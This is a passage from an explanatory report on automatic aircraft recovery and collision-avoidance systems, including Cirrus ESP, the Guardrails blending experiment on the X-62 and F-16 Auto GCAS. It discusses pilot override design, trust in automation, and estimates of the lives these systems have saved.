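Its simulation suggests that ESP first resisted the pilot's pull into the stall, then came on at 45 degrees of bank and cut out moments later at 75 degrees. Investigators could not determine whether the changing forces, or the distraction they caused, contributed to the failed recovery.

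A video from the previous day shows a clearer conflict between the pilot and ESP. After another stall, the pilot deliberately lowered the nose about 25 degrees to regain speed, and ESP engaged the autopilot to level the aircraft. The pilot still let the speed reach 183 knots, above the 175-knot limit, before he stopped the acceleration and disconnected the autopilot.

These accidents show limits of the design, but not how many other accidents ESP has prevented. When Cirrus began offering ESP, FlightGlobal wrote that pilots with it and other new speed-related aids should be "virtually immune" to various loss-of-control accidents. The fatal accident rate for Cirrus aircraft later fell to 0.32 per 100,000 flight hours, according to AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends*. But AVweb largely credits training that encouraged pilots to use the parachute sooner. AVweb's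 *Cirrus At 25* also links the lower rate to the parachute, which pilots used ten times in 2018.

No published study seems to separate the effect of ESP from the effects of the parachute and training. If ESP prevented one fatal accident in five, and aircraft without it had fatal accidents at the Cirrus rate, a study comparing equal flight hours with and without ESP would need about 56 million hours in each group to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. The group without ESP would have 180 fatal accidents over those hours.

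### The Guardrails experiment

ESP pushes against the pilot's hands. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, software can change the pilot's command before it reaches the control surfaces. Engineers tested a gradual version of this, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used for flight research.

Guardrails is based on control barrier functions, which turn a safety limit into a restriction on commands. The engineer defines a quantity *h* that is positive when the aircraft is inside the limit and zero at its edge. In the simplest version, a command is acceptable if

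rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. For an altitude floor, *h* can be the height above the floor. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second, and one 100 feet above it at up to 10. The permitted rate of descent shrinks to zero at the floor.

A real aircraft cannot change its rate of descent instantly, so Altunkaya and Özkol also restrict vertical acceleration. In their simulated F-16, a second set of barrier functions checks the automatic recovery's own commands so that the recovery does not stall or overstress the aircraft while avoiding the ground.

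Most such filters repeatedly solve an optimization problem to find the acceptable command closest to the pilot's. Guardrails uses a simpler method. Its software continuously simulates a backup maneuver, a level turn through 180 degrees, starting from the aircraft's present state. In essence, *h* is then the smallest margin that would remain at any point in that turn. The software mixes the two commands according to this margin:

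command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × max(0, *h*))

The factor λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, which leaves the pilot in control, and reaches 1 when no margin remains. The constant β sets how late and how sharply control shifts to the backup.

For example, suppose a pilot pushes the nose down toward an altitude floor with a 0.5 g command while the backup commands a 2 g pull. With an illustrative β of 0.005 per foot, the two commands blend as follows.

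| Smallest predicted margin | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 0.01 | 0.51 g |
| 500 ft | 0.08 | 0.62 g |
| 200 ft | 0.37 | 1.05 g |
| 50 ft | 0.78 | 1.67 g |
| 0 ft | 1.00 | 2.00 g |

An aircraft in a shallow descent stops steepening its path at about 1 g. So with a margin of 200 feet, the pilot's push no longer affects the path, and with a smaller margin, the aircraft starts to pull up while the pilot is still pushing.

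The engineers tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. They ran 14 scenarios over five flights, and the pilot often tried to break the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports success in all 14, apart from small overshoots of the g limit.

- In the load test, the pilot pulled hard and requested far more than the 4 g limit. The measured load exceeded it by only a fraction of a g.
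- In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never reached 1.
- In a test with a geofence, an invisible boundary that the aircraft must not cross, the pilot rolled hard toward the boundary for about 25 seconds. The aircraft continued to fly alongside it.
- The hardest tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot attacked them repeatedly over ten minutes.

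In the geofence test, λ was approximately 1 while the pilot was rolling toward the boundary, so the software had almost complete control, even though the paper emphasizes that the pilot keeps partial control. Blending avoided a sudden takeover, but the end result was much the same as if the software had taken over.

The altitude test revealed a different problem. When the pilot kept pushing toward the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As the backup raised the aircraft, the margin grew and λ fell, so the pilot's push took effect again. A sharper blend would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot near the limit, which the engineers wanted to avoid.

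The paper lists other limitations. Guardrails activated rather far from the altitude floor. The g limit capped the command without accounting for how the aircraft would respond, which explains the overshoots. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Guardrails did not control speed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

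Deliberate attacks are a demanding test of whether a pilot can force the aircraft past a limit. But the floor was imaginary and thousands of feet above the ground, so the tests did not show how well Guardrails would work over uneven terrain or with an error in a terrain map. The attacking pilots also knew that Guardrails was limiting their inputs.

### Who is flying, and what if nobody is

Shared control could confuse a pilot who does not know how it works. When Auto GCAS pulls up, the maneuver is obvious. Under Guardrails, the effect of the same stick movement varies with the margin, and the engineers deliberately made the change gradual so that it would not feel abrupt. A pilot might mistake the weaker response for a control failure and push harder.

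Pilots can at least feel ESP through the controls, but they may still not recognize it. In the Caravan, no display shows that ESP is acting on pitch. The Caravan's pilot had 11,720 flight hours, but videos of his earlier flights suggest that he was unfamiliar with ESP, and he did not mention its forces while flying. The smoothness that AOPA's writer found reassuring could make ESP harder to recognize for a pilot who has not trained with it.

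Shared control also works poorly when the pilot has fainted. When the F-16 student fainted over Arizona, the aircraft descended too fast for a system with ESP's ten-second delay. ESP would probably have cut out anyway, because the aircraft's bank and dive angles were beyond its limits. ESP suits a slower emergency, such as a gradual spiral at cruising altitude.

Guardrails would do better in principle, since λ rises to 1 as the margin disappears, whatever the pilot does. But it returns control as soon as the margin grows. If an unconscious pilot were slumped against the stick, the aircraft might bounce along the limit, as it did when the test pilot kept pushing, instead of climbing away. A latched recovery, like Auto GCAS's, avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is clear.

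Blending also has to start earlier than a last-moment recovery. The recovery pulls hard from the start, but a blend increases its pull gradually and so needs more room. An airline pilot rarely flies near the limits and might never notice the blending, but a fighter pilot diving at a ground target would feel the controls change on nearly every pass.

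## Leaving the final say to the pilot

Guardrails and Auto GCAS are both based on the assumption that, close to a limit, the computer's command is better than the pilot's. Supporters of pilot authority accept that this is usually true but want the pilot to be able to refuse the command when it is not. Most automatic maneuvers allow this in some form. The disagreement is about how easy it should be to refuse, because the pilot who most needs a recovery may also be the most likely to cancel it.

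### Why pilots want a veto

The FAA holds the crew responsible for the flight even while TCAS is issuing instructions, which would be hard to justify if the crew could not change the flight path.

Pilots may also know things that the sensors do not detect. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and refueling because engineers anticipated those situations. A pilot can recognize one that nobody anticipated, such as another aircraft directly overhead when the system is about to pull up.

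Finally, the pilot is the last defense against a faulty system, which matters most where the equipment is least reliable. LeClair and colleagues' FAA-sponsored roadmap for certifying Auto GCAS on light aircraft would allow faulty activations that create a risk of collision up to once per 100,000 flight hours en route and once per 10,000 hours near airports. The roadmap relies on clear alerts and emergency procedures so that the pilot can step in.

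A rough calculation shows how much that help matters. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2019, or about ten per million. Suppose one in ten of these is a CFIT accident that Auto GCAS would prevent. The system then prevents one crash per million hours. At the permitted en route limit, it also produces ten dangerous faulty activations in that time. If nobody stops these activations and one in ten ends in a crash, the system causes as many crashes as it prevents.

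If pilots have an override and use it to stop nine in ten of the faulty activations that would otherwise end in a crash, the system would cause only one crash per ten million hours. The override would do more harm than good only if pilots canceled more than 90 percent of the recoveries they needed.

If engineers make the faults a hundred times rarer, the override does net harm once pilots wrongly cancel about one needed recovery in a hundred. The case for an easy-to-use override therefore weakens as the system becomes more reliable.

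The calculation also assumes that pilots can tell a faulty activation from a real one. LeClair and colleagues expect them to do this in clear daylight, even at fairly low altitude. In cloud, a pilot has to check the maneuver against other instruments first, and the aircraft may hit the ground before the pilot has decided.

### The pilots' federation's conditions

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations does not oppose automatic avoidance. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014) responds to the Airbus mode that flies RAs, which European regulators had certified for the A380. (Its "Auto ACAS" is the airliner function, not the fighter system of the same name.) The paper credits the mode with avoiding overreactions and maneuvers in the wrong direction, and then sets seven conditions for such systems:

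- The system should work through the flight director, so that the crew can either let the autopilot fly the RA or follow the guidance by hand.
- It should be able to fly every type of RA, with a maneuver large enough to resolve the conflict but gentle enough not to injure people in the cabin. It should not act below 1,500 feet above the ground.
- The pilot should be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the maneuver.
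- A warning should come before any automatic change of flight path.
- The system should be able to guide the aircraft back to its cleared path afterward.
- The displays should clearly show that the maneuver will avoid the predicted point of closest approach.
- The system should fit in with the aircraft's other critical warnings, so that the most urgent one takes priority.

The Airbus mode meets most of these. The traffic advisory normally gives the crew notice, the pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time, and terrain warnings take priority. But TCAS can issue RAs down to about 1,000 feet, so the mode can act in a 500-foot band where the federation wants it to stay inactive.

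The condition about displays is the hardest to meet. The red and green zones on the vertical speed scale tell a pilot what rate to fly, but they do not show how far apart the two aircraft will pass. Without that information, the pilot has little basis for accepting or refusing the maneuver and must trust the system or guess.

SESAR holds that crews should not be able to disable the automatic response in advance while TCAS still issues RAs. This conflicts less than it seems to with the federation's third condition, because SESAR is mainly worried about crews that do not intend to follow the RA at all. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot early still has the flight director's guidance and is still expected to follow the RA.

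### How the F-16 testers changed their minds

Engineers from the US Air Force, Lockheed Martin, NASA and Sweden tested an early Auto GCAS in the fall of 1998, in more than 350 maneuvers over 29 flights. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a magazine writer's account of the tests, explains that the engineers at first let the pilot override the system at any time because pilots insisted on keeping final authority.

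Testing over varied terrain and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed their view. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, said that even a slight override in the wrong direction would send the aircraft below the minimum altitude the pilot had set. With an override of 0.3 seconds, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet.

That figure fits the speeds involved. In the 2016 dive over Arizona, the F-16 was losing about 900 feet every second, so a 0.3-second pause in the recovery would have lost it another 270 feet. Rolling the wrong way loses more altitude. The test aircraft rolled upright at 180 degrees per second. A pilot who rolled it the other way at that rate for 0.3 seconds would add 54 degrees of bank, which would take another 0.3 seconds to undo. In that time, the aircraft would lose about 540 feet in total.

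The same mistake matters much less in slower aircraft. The table shows the height lost to a 0.3-second pause, or the vertical separation lost for the airliner, alongside how long each aircraft can wait when the system acts.

| Situation | Vertical speed | Lost in 0.3 s | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, 55° dive at 652 knots | 900 ft/s | 270 ft | 0.25 to 0.8 s |
| F-16, 10° dive at 450 knots | 130 ft/s | 40 ft | 0.25 to 0.8 s |
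| Light aircraft descending at 2,000 ft/min | 33 ft/s | 10 ft | 4 to 10 s |
| Airliner climbing in response to an RA | 28 ft/s | 9 ft | about 9 s |

The F-16 figures for time to spare are the design values Burns gave. LeClair and colleagues consider the range for light aircraft acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot. The airliner figure is how long the pilot in the earlier example can wait and still meet TCAS's separation target.

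Acting at the last moment avoids needless interventions, but it leaves almost no time to recover from a mistaken override. At the lower end of the F-16's range, a 0.3-second interruption uses up the entire margin.

Pilots could easily make such a mistake, because a hand resting on the stick might well move unintentionally during the recovery. If the aircraft is upside down with its nose low, the recovery starts with a push that throws the pilot up against the straps. In one demonstration, the push sent a heavy data cartridge through the cover of its storage case and into the canopy. The roll that follows begins faster than any pilot could command by hand, and the 5 g pull comes after it.

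A more serious problem is that a disoriented pilot may undo the recovery. One of the 1998 tests imitated accidents in which pilots wearing night-vision goggles lost sight of the horizon. The pilot believes the wings are about level, but the aircraft is banked at 90 degrees and its nose is dropping. When Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright, the pilot may feel that it is tipping onto its side and try to roll it back.

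An Aviation Week writer who flew in the back seat for these demonstrations recalled the flight in *Stark Terror, Close Calls Highlight Navigation System Evaluations* (2019) as one of the most dramatic of a 40-year career. The writer had been briefed and knew what was coming, unlike a pilot who triggers a real recovery.

### What the stick does during a recovery

The testers' solution was to block the inputs most likely to ruin the recovery and keep those that could help. During an automatic recovery:

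- Moving the stick sideways or pressing the rudder pedals has no effect.
- Pulling back adds to the pull-up, up to the limit that keeps the wings from stalling.
- Pressing the paddle switch, at the base of the stick, cancels the recovery.
- Pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force also cancels it.

A pilot can therefore still stop the maneuver, but it takes a deliberate action. Small or confused movements are not enough.

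Kamlet (2018), in *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation*, repeats his earlier statement that the system locks the controls. It does lock roll and yaw, but not pitch, and the student over Arizona was able to add to the pull.

The evidence for the roll and yaw lockout comes from the 1998 test team. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, repeats the team's account in a list of possible hazards of using Auto GCAS more widely. Operational F-16s may differ in details such as the 19-pound threshold.

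The design requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list also let the pilot start a recovery manually. The test aircraft used the gun trigger for this, and pilots pulled it whenever a dive went further than they were comfortable with. A pilot who realizes he is disoriented can therefore have the system take over before it would do so by itself.

### Disconnecting in civil aircraft

An airline pilot who disconnects the autopilot during an RA still has the flight director's guidance and several seconds to start flying the maneuver. An F-16 pilot who cancels a pull-up half a second before it is too late has no comparable guidance or time.

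The roadmap for light aircraft requires a manual disconnect that gives the pilot immediate control, rather than adopting the fighter's lockout. The disconnect would most likely be the same button that already disconnects the autopilot. FAA guidance for autopilots accepts either a quick disconnect or an autopilot that the pilot can physically overpower. A brief mistake in a light aircraft is usually recoverable because there are four to ten seconds to spare.

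One risk of using a familiar button is that a startled pilot may press it out of habit. LeClair and colleagues recommend several precautions. A visual cue should appear just before the system acts, without a sound, which might become a nuisance. Once the maneuver starts, a distinct warning should appear in the pilot's main field of view. If the pilot disconnects the system, that warning should stay on as long as the terrain is a threat. The disconnect alert may also differ from the usual one, to remind the pilot that the danger has not passed.

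These precautions should help a pilot who pressed the button by mistake and can still read the display, but they will do less for one who believes the display is wrong.

The roadmap also differs from the F-16's system in how the recovery ends. The fighter's system hands back control as soon as the aircraft is clear, so that the pilot can resume the mission. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues prefer that the autopilot keep climbing on the same heading until the pilot takes over, because a pilot who has nearly hit a mountain may not understand what happened and could fly back toward it. They advise against leveling off at once, because higher ground may still be ahead. Their document is a proposal and not FAA policy.

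### Canceling, reducing and switching off

Pilots who dislike an automatic maneuver have three options, which leave them with very different amounts of protection.

| Choice | Example | Protection that remains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Paddle switch, autopilot disconnect | Full protection in the next emergency | Canceling a recovery that was needed |
| Reduced protection | Auto GCAS's "min" setting | A recovery with smaller safety buffers | An error larger than the buffer |
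| Disabling | Off switch | None | Fainting, or forgetting to switch it back on |

Because Auto GCAS acts so late, a pilot who overrides it wrongly will probably not get a second chance.

A pilot who reduces the protection accepts a smaller risk for a longer period. In the 1998 aircraft, pilots chose the minimum height above the ground that the system would maintain. For a low-level route through desert hills, test pilot Kevin Prosser set it to 50 feet and removed the warning chevrons from his display. He then flew about 200 feet above the ground at more than 500 knots, over power lines and down the far sides of ridges, and the system made no needless recoveries. With a setting of 200 feet, crossing a peak at constant altitude triggered only a brief, gentle pull.

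This flight supports making the margin adjustable, since a pilot who can reduce the protection has less reason to switch it off. But a margin that is adequate in level flight may be too small in a dive. When the test pilots dived at a mountainside at 30 degrees, none of them would set the minimum altitude below 100 feet. At about 400 knots, the aircraft loses that much height in 0.3 seconds, so even a small error in the map or the predicted recovery could matter.

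Disabling the system also removes protection at times the pilot did not intend. A pilot might switch it off for a few gunnery passes and then faint in a turn on the way home. The automatic standby modes avoid this problem. For example, the system goes on standby when a pilot lowers the landing gear for a practice approach and comes back on when the pilot raises it. A manual off switch could also turn the system back on after a set time, but the pilot would have to know when that time was up.

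### Crashes with the protection off

The clearest documented cases involve warnings rather than automatic maneuvers. The NTSB issued safety recommendations in 2017 and 2018 after crashes into terrain in which pilots had manually inhibited their terrain warnings. LeClair and colleagues say the pilots did this because of frequent nuisance alerts. A committee of RTCA, a US aviation standards organization, later proposed sixteen possible remedies, including a certified warning system based on NASA's ground avoidance software.

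The standard for light aircraft is meant to let pilots cruise at 500 feet or more above the ground without alerts. A pilot who regularly works below that height may hear "Terrain" on many safe flights and understandably get into the habit of silencing the warning, so it is still off when the terrain really is in the way.

It is hard to find public cases in which a pilot switched off or canceled an automatic recovery and then crashed. These crashes are not necessarily rare, because few types of aircraft have automatic recovery systems and air forces do not publish everything their investigators learn. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which crews had cutout switches for stopping a faulty automatic function, show why pilots want such controls but not how often pilots would misuse them.

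The best direct evidence of harm from overrides is therefore still the F-16 tests, in which pilots broke through an artificial floor rather than hitting the ground. Those tests show convincingly how much height an aircraft loses because of a wrong input. They are weaker evidence of how often a frightened pilot would make one, because the test pilots were alert and expected the maneuver.

### Why an off switch can increase trust

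Hobbs and colleagues report that an important reason pilots trusted Auto GCAS was that they could turn it off. Lyons and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to something else, in this case a machine. An off switch limits that vulnerability, because a pilot can try the system on ordinary flights and stop using it if it behaves badly, instead of having to accept in advance every fault it might ever have.

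The switch also gives engineers a strong reason to prevent needless recoveries, because pilots can turn off a system that annoys them.

However, the evidence for the effect is thin. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues identified four main sources of trust: few false alarms, high reliability, the chevrons and a familiar maneuver. The off switch was not among them, although the researchers noted that trust matters because pilots can turn the system off.

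Once an aircraft has Auto GCAS, an off switch can only reduce how long the system protects the pilot. The switch therefore saves lives overall only if pilots would otherwise have resisted the system or found another way around it. The Air Force had good reason to expect that they would, because F-16 pilots had ignored or switched off their ground warnings for years. But the case for the switch weakens as pilots experience recoveries that they needed.

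## How many lives automatic recovery has saved

Auto GCAS has the longest public record of saving lives of any automatic maneuver in aviation. Lockheed Martin credits it with keeping 12 US Air Force F-16s and their 13 pilots from hitting the ground since late 2014. The evidence for AP/FD TCAS comes mainly from simulations, and Autoland has landed an aircraft in a real emergency once.

### The count since 2014

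Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, was still giving these figures in December 2026 and said "at least" 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). One of the 12 aircraft was presumably a two-seater, which would explain the extra pilot.

An older Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. It may predate the latest save, or it may include an F-22. In 2022, Lockheed Martin credited the software with saving 11 F-16 pilots and one F-22 pilot, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. That also makes 12 pilots, and 11 aircraft if one was a two-seater.

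The number of saves grew steadily at first. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system had saved four pilots by August 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported eight prevented crashes after five years of service, and AFRL reported ten after a save in July 2020.

The published total has risen by only two since then. Ten saves in just under six years is about 1.7 a year, and at that rate there should have been about 11 more by December 2026. If saves happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of so small an increase is about one in a thousand. In April 2022, The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) already put the total at 12 F-16s.

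The public figure of 13 pilots saved is probably out of date, since Lockheed Martin's page still describes the F-35 installation of June 2019 as a future event. F-16 pilots may instead have got into fewer dangerous dives, but the figure is best treated as a minimum.

### Deciding what would have happened

To confirm a save, investigators have to judge what the pilot would have done without the system, but recorded data can only show what the aircraft did. Even the instructor who watched the F-16 pull out over Arizona in 2016 could not tell at first whether the system or his student had flown the recovery. According to Shapiro, they worked it out after the flight from the head-up display video.

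Auto GCAS acts so late that most activations should involve a pilot who was about to crash, which makes it easier to judge whether an activation saved a life. But investigators have to exclude activations that interrupt an alert pilot during a ground attack.

Two F-16 pilots fainted over the Nevada Test and Training Range in 2020, one in January and one in July. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that they lost consciousness at 15,800 and 17,000 feet, and that the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both woke during the pull-up and helped with it, like the student over Arizona. The Air Force Safety Center concluded that their own actions would have come too late, a judgment that depends on a few seconds, as it does in the Arizona case.

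The table lists six events for which the Air Force has released useful details.

| Date and place | Aircraft | Cause | Who or what ended the dive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016, Arizona | F-16 | G-LOC | System, then pilot and system | Save |
| December 2016, Gulf of Mexico | F-22 | Disorientation | Pilot, after a warning | Disputed |
| January 2020, Nevada | F-16 | G-LOC | System, then pilot and system | Save |
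| June 2020, Alaska | F-22 | Disorientation | System | Save |
| July 2020, Nevada | F-16 | G-LOC | System, then pilot and system | Save |
| March 2021, Pacific | F-22 | Distraction | System | Disputed |

These events are probably not typical. The Aviationist names disorientation as the most common cause of saves, yet all three F-16 pilots in the table had fainted.

### Three F-22 events, one or three saves

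The Safety Center and the F-22 program office count all three F-22 events as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska, citing a Defense Department review of the accident reports and pilot interviews. The company could not run its usual analysis because it had little data from the F-22's system, which uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map.

The Alaska event is the clearest example. The pilot was flying in cloud and concentrating on a display when the aircraft rolled to 135 degrees of bank and its nose dropped. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles per hour, and the recovery ended only about 2,600 feet above the ground.

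During a practice dogfight over the Pacific, the pilot was looking for another aircraft and let the nose drop toward the water. The system took over at 4,520 feet, in a 42-degree dive at about 800 miles per hour, and the aircraft got down to 1,730 feet. It was losing about 785 feet per second when the system took over, so the same recovery could have started about 2.2 seconds later and just cleared the water. This was a save unless the pilot would have looked ahead within those two seconds and pulled as hard as the system did, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

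The Gulf of Mexico event is the weakest of the three because the pilot recovered by hand after a warning at 1,540 feet, with no automatic maneuver. The published figures are also odd. The aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute, or 157 feet per second, but its lowest altitude was 1,430 feet, only 110 feet below the warning altitude. To stop the descent in that distance, the pilot would have had to pull about 4.5 g the moment the warning sounded. Either the figures are imprecise or the pilot had already begun to recover.

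The Safety Center reasoned that the pilot "likely would have flown below the 1,000 feet floor or impacted the water", but only the second would be a crash. At that rate of descent, the F-22 was almost ten seconds from the water when the warning sounded.

A more careful total would add up the probability that each aircraft would have crashed without the system, instead of counting every save as one prevented crash. For example, if that probability was 80 percent in each of the 12 F-16 saves, the total would be 9.6 prevented crashes.

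### Saves compared with earlier crashes

The official count can be checked against how often F-16s used to hit the ground. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 CFIT accidents and 24 deaths in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 accidents a year.

In 2022, roughly two thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had Auto GCAS. Two thirds of the old rate of 2.6 crashes a year is about 1.7, which matches the yearly rate of recorded saves up to July 2020. If investigators had credited the system with far too many saves, the save rate should have been higher than the old crash rate.

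The match may be partly luck. The Air Force had more F-16s in the 1990s than it has now, so today's fleet would probably have fewer than 1.7 such crashes a year without the system. Pilots' training and missions have changed too. Still, the count seems about right.

Any one aircraft rarely needs the system. With about 600 aircraft equipped, 1.7 saves a year is about one save per 350 years of aircraft service, or roughly one per 90,000 flight hours if each aircraft flies 250 hours a year.

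A comparison of CFIT losses before and after 2014 would be better evidence, but the Air Force does not seem to have published one for equipped and unequipped aircraft. Estimates of the share of losses caused by CFIT also vary. Lockheed Martin attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses to CFIT, while AFRL attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. The lower figure may cover more types of aircraft or different years.

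Fainting does not always lead to a crash, either. The Safety Center recorded eight cases of G-LOC across several types of aircraft in fiscal year 2020. The emergency software activated in only two, and nobody was hurt in any of the eight. Counting every faint as a likely death would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of lives saved.

### Forecasts and results

Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet. It has already saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and the fleet has many years of flying left.

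The forecast has fewer lives saved than aircraft saved because pilots sometimes survive such crashes. From 1992 to 2004, 34 crashes killed 24 people, or about 0.7 per crash. At that rate, saving 14 aircraft would save about 10 lives, which matches the forecast. The official count of 13 lives saved instead includes everyone on board the 12 aircraft saved so far. At the earlier rate, saving those aircraft would have prevented between eight and nine deaths. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a pilot who has fainted cannot eject.

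For the F-35, the program office predicted that the system would prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft. If each aircraft serves for 30 years, that is one collision prevented for every 3,700 years of aircraft service, about a tenth of the rate seen in the F-16. The forecast could be too low, or F-35 pilots may be less likely than F-16 pilots to lose track of the ground.

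There is too little evidence to say how many lives automatic recovery has saved in the F-35. Asia Times reported in 2020 that the F-35A had recorded no saves, although 92 percent of the US aircraft had suitable software. Installation had begun only a year earlier, so a save would not have been certain even at the F-16's rate. No F-35 save seems to have become public since.

AFRL's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal CFIT crashes comes from studying past accidents. Twelve saves are too few to confirm it, because a system that worked only 78 percent of the time would still succeed in 12 emergencies in a row about one time in twenty.

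### Crashes it did not prevent

Testing the 98 percent claim would also require a full list of the failures. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, told AFRL that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the newer F-16s that carry it. Before the system entered service, a test pilot on the project had similarly expected the CFIT rate to drop "to nearly zero", according to DefenceTalk.

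No one can fully accept this without an explanation of why a member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's F-16 display team, died in training after G-LOC in 2018. Popular Science does not report whether the aircraft had Auto GCAS or whether the system was active. An equipped aircraft could still hit the ground if the system was on standby, a component failed, or the pilot canceled the recovery. But these remain possibilities without a public investigation that identifies one of them as the cause.

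Auto GCAS also does not prevent midair collisions, which AFRL says cause about 24 percent of F-16 losses. According to AFRL, the combined system, Auto ICAS, was technically ready after flight tests in 2017 but lacked a data link fast and secure enough for operational use. The Pentagon projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots in the F-16 and F-35 fleets by 2040.

### Why it took almost thirty years

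The early version that flew in the mid-1980s worked, according to NLR, but operational aircraft could not yet store enough data. Shapiro writes that by the early 1990s, digital maps had improved and the system was fully functional. The program then stopped because of an analysis of crashes involving disoriented pilots.

In 2003, the laboratory asked Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review the program. He found that the analysis counted accidents but not the hours flown. Ten crashes in 100,000 hours are a serious problem, but the same number in several million hours may not be. Without the hours, nobody could tell which aircraft or kinds of flying were the most dangerous.

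Mapes checked the accident reports and obtained the flying hours. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He said a single technology could address more than three quarters of the deaths.

Less than a year later, he made his case at a military safety conference in Florida, citing an estimate that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 in replacement aircraft. Cost savings seem to have mattered a great deal, since both NLR and FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* say they finally convinced the Pentagon.

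The figure of $65 saved per dollar spent is hard to reconcile with the F-16 forecast. Savings of $530 million would imply that the whole program cost about $8 million, which is implausibly low. The Air Force also expected savings of more than $18 billion once the F-22 and F-35 had the system, which would imply a more plausible cost of about $280 million.

The 34 accidents that Fabara counted happened while a working system was waiting for approval or still in development. If the Air Force had installed it early enough to prevent half of them, it would have saved 17 aircraft, more than the official count since 2014. An F-16 without the system crashed in 2001, killing the photographer Judson Brohmer and Major Aaron George, a pilot from the test squadron that later proved the system. The squadron's commander told Thuloweit that an automatic recovery could have saved them.

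Even after approval, the older F-16s had to wait for Auto GCAS because it is a software update and their analog flight control computers had no software to update. Engineers first had to add digital cards to those computers. Lockheed Martin expected to start equipping these aircraft in 2020, but the Safety Center later moved the date to early 2022 for more than 300 of them.

### From the F-16 to other fleets

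The Air Force began installing the system on its F-35As in July 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated Into First F-35s* (2019). By then the system had been saving lives for several years, and the F-35 already had digital flight controls.

The US Navy and Marine Corps had similar losses but were slower to adopt automatic recovery. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Life or Death 250 Milliseconds* counts 40 F/A-18s lost between 2006 and 2016. Fourteen flew into the ground or collided in midair, and these accounted for 73 percent of the deaths and half the cost. In April 2026, Briggs reported that the older Hornets were due to begin receiving ATAWS that year. Canada also plans to install an automatic system on its Hornets.

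The newer Super Hornet has taken longer. In 2018, a House committee included a provision in its defense bill directing the Navy to install automatic ground avoidance on the aircraft. Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System* quotes the program manager, Captain David Kindley, as saying installation would not be difficult but testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". According to Aviation Week, little happened for years afterward.

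In October 2024, an EA-18G Growler, the electronic warfare version of the Super Hornet, hit terrain near Mount Rainier in Washington State, killing both crew members. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the Navy asked for $18 million for Auto GCAS and acknowledged that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. It began looking for suppliers in November 2025. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that installation on the Super Hornet and the Growler will follow. Australia, which also flies both aircraft, is preparing the same upgrade, and the US Air Force is working on systems for the F-15 and the T-7 trainer.

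Pressure for Auto GCAS also grew in Taiwan after one of its F-16Vs, an upgraded version of the fighter, crashed into the sea in early January 2026. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in the newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), says the defense ministry wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work on the system. The United States released new flight control software in July, and the two sides began testing it.

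Israel's defense ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with automatic recovery, as Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on December 2, 2026. Israeli pilots will get the system 12 years after the first American squadrons and about four decades after the first test flights.

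## How often automatic systems act without need

Air forces publicize the pilots Auto GCAS has saved, but they say much less about how often it has interrupted pilots who were in no danger. The best public figures on needless interventions come from light aircraft. The FAA sponsored two evaluations of related versions of one ground avoidance system, and the results seem to conflict. At the University of Tulsa, Hook, Urban and colleagues calculated in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) that the software would have intervened on about a third of ordinary flights. LeClair and colleagues, at the company Blackbird Aerospace, flew a related version for 61 hours and described its nuisance level as low.

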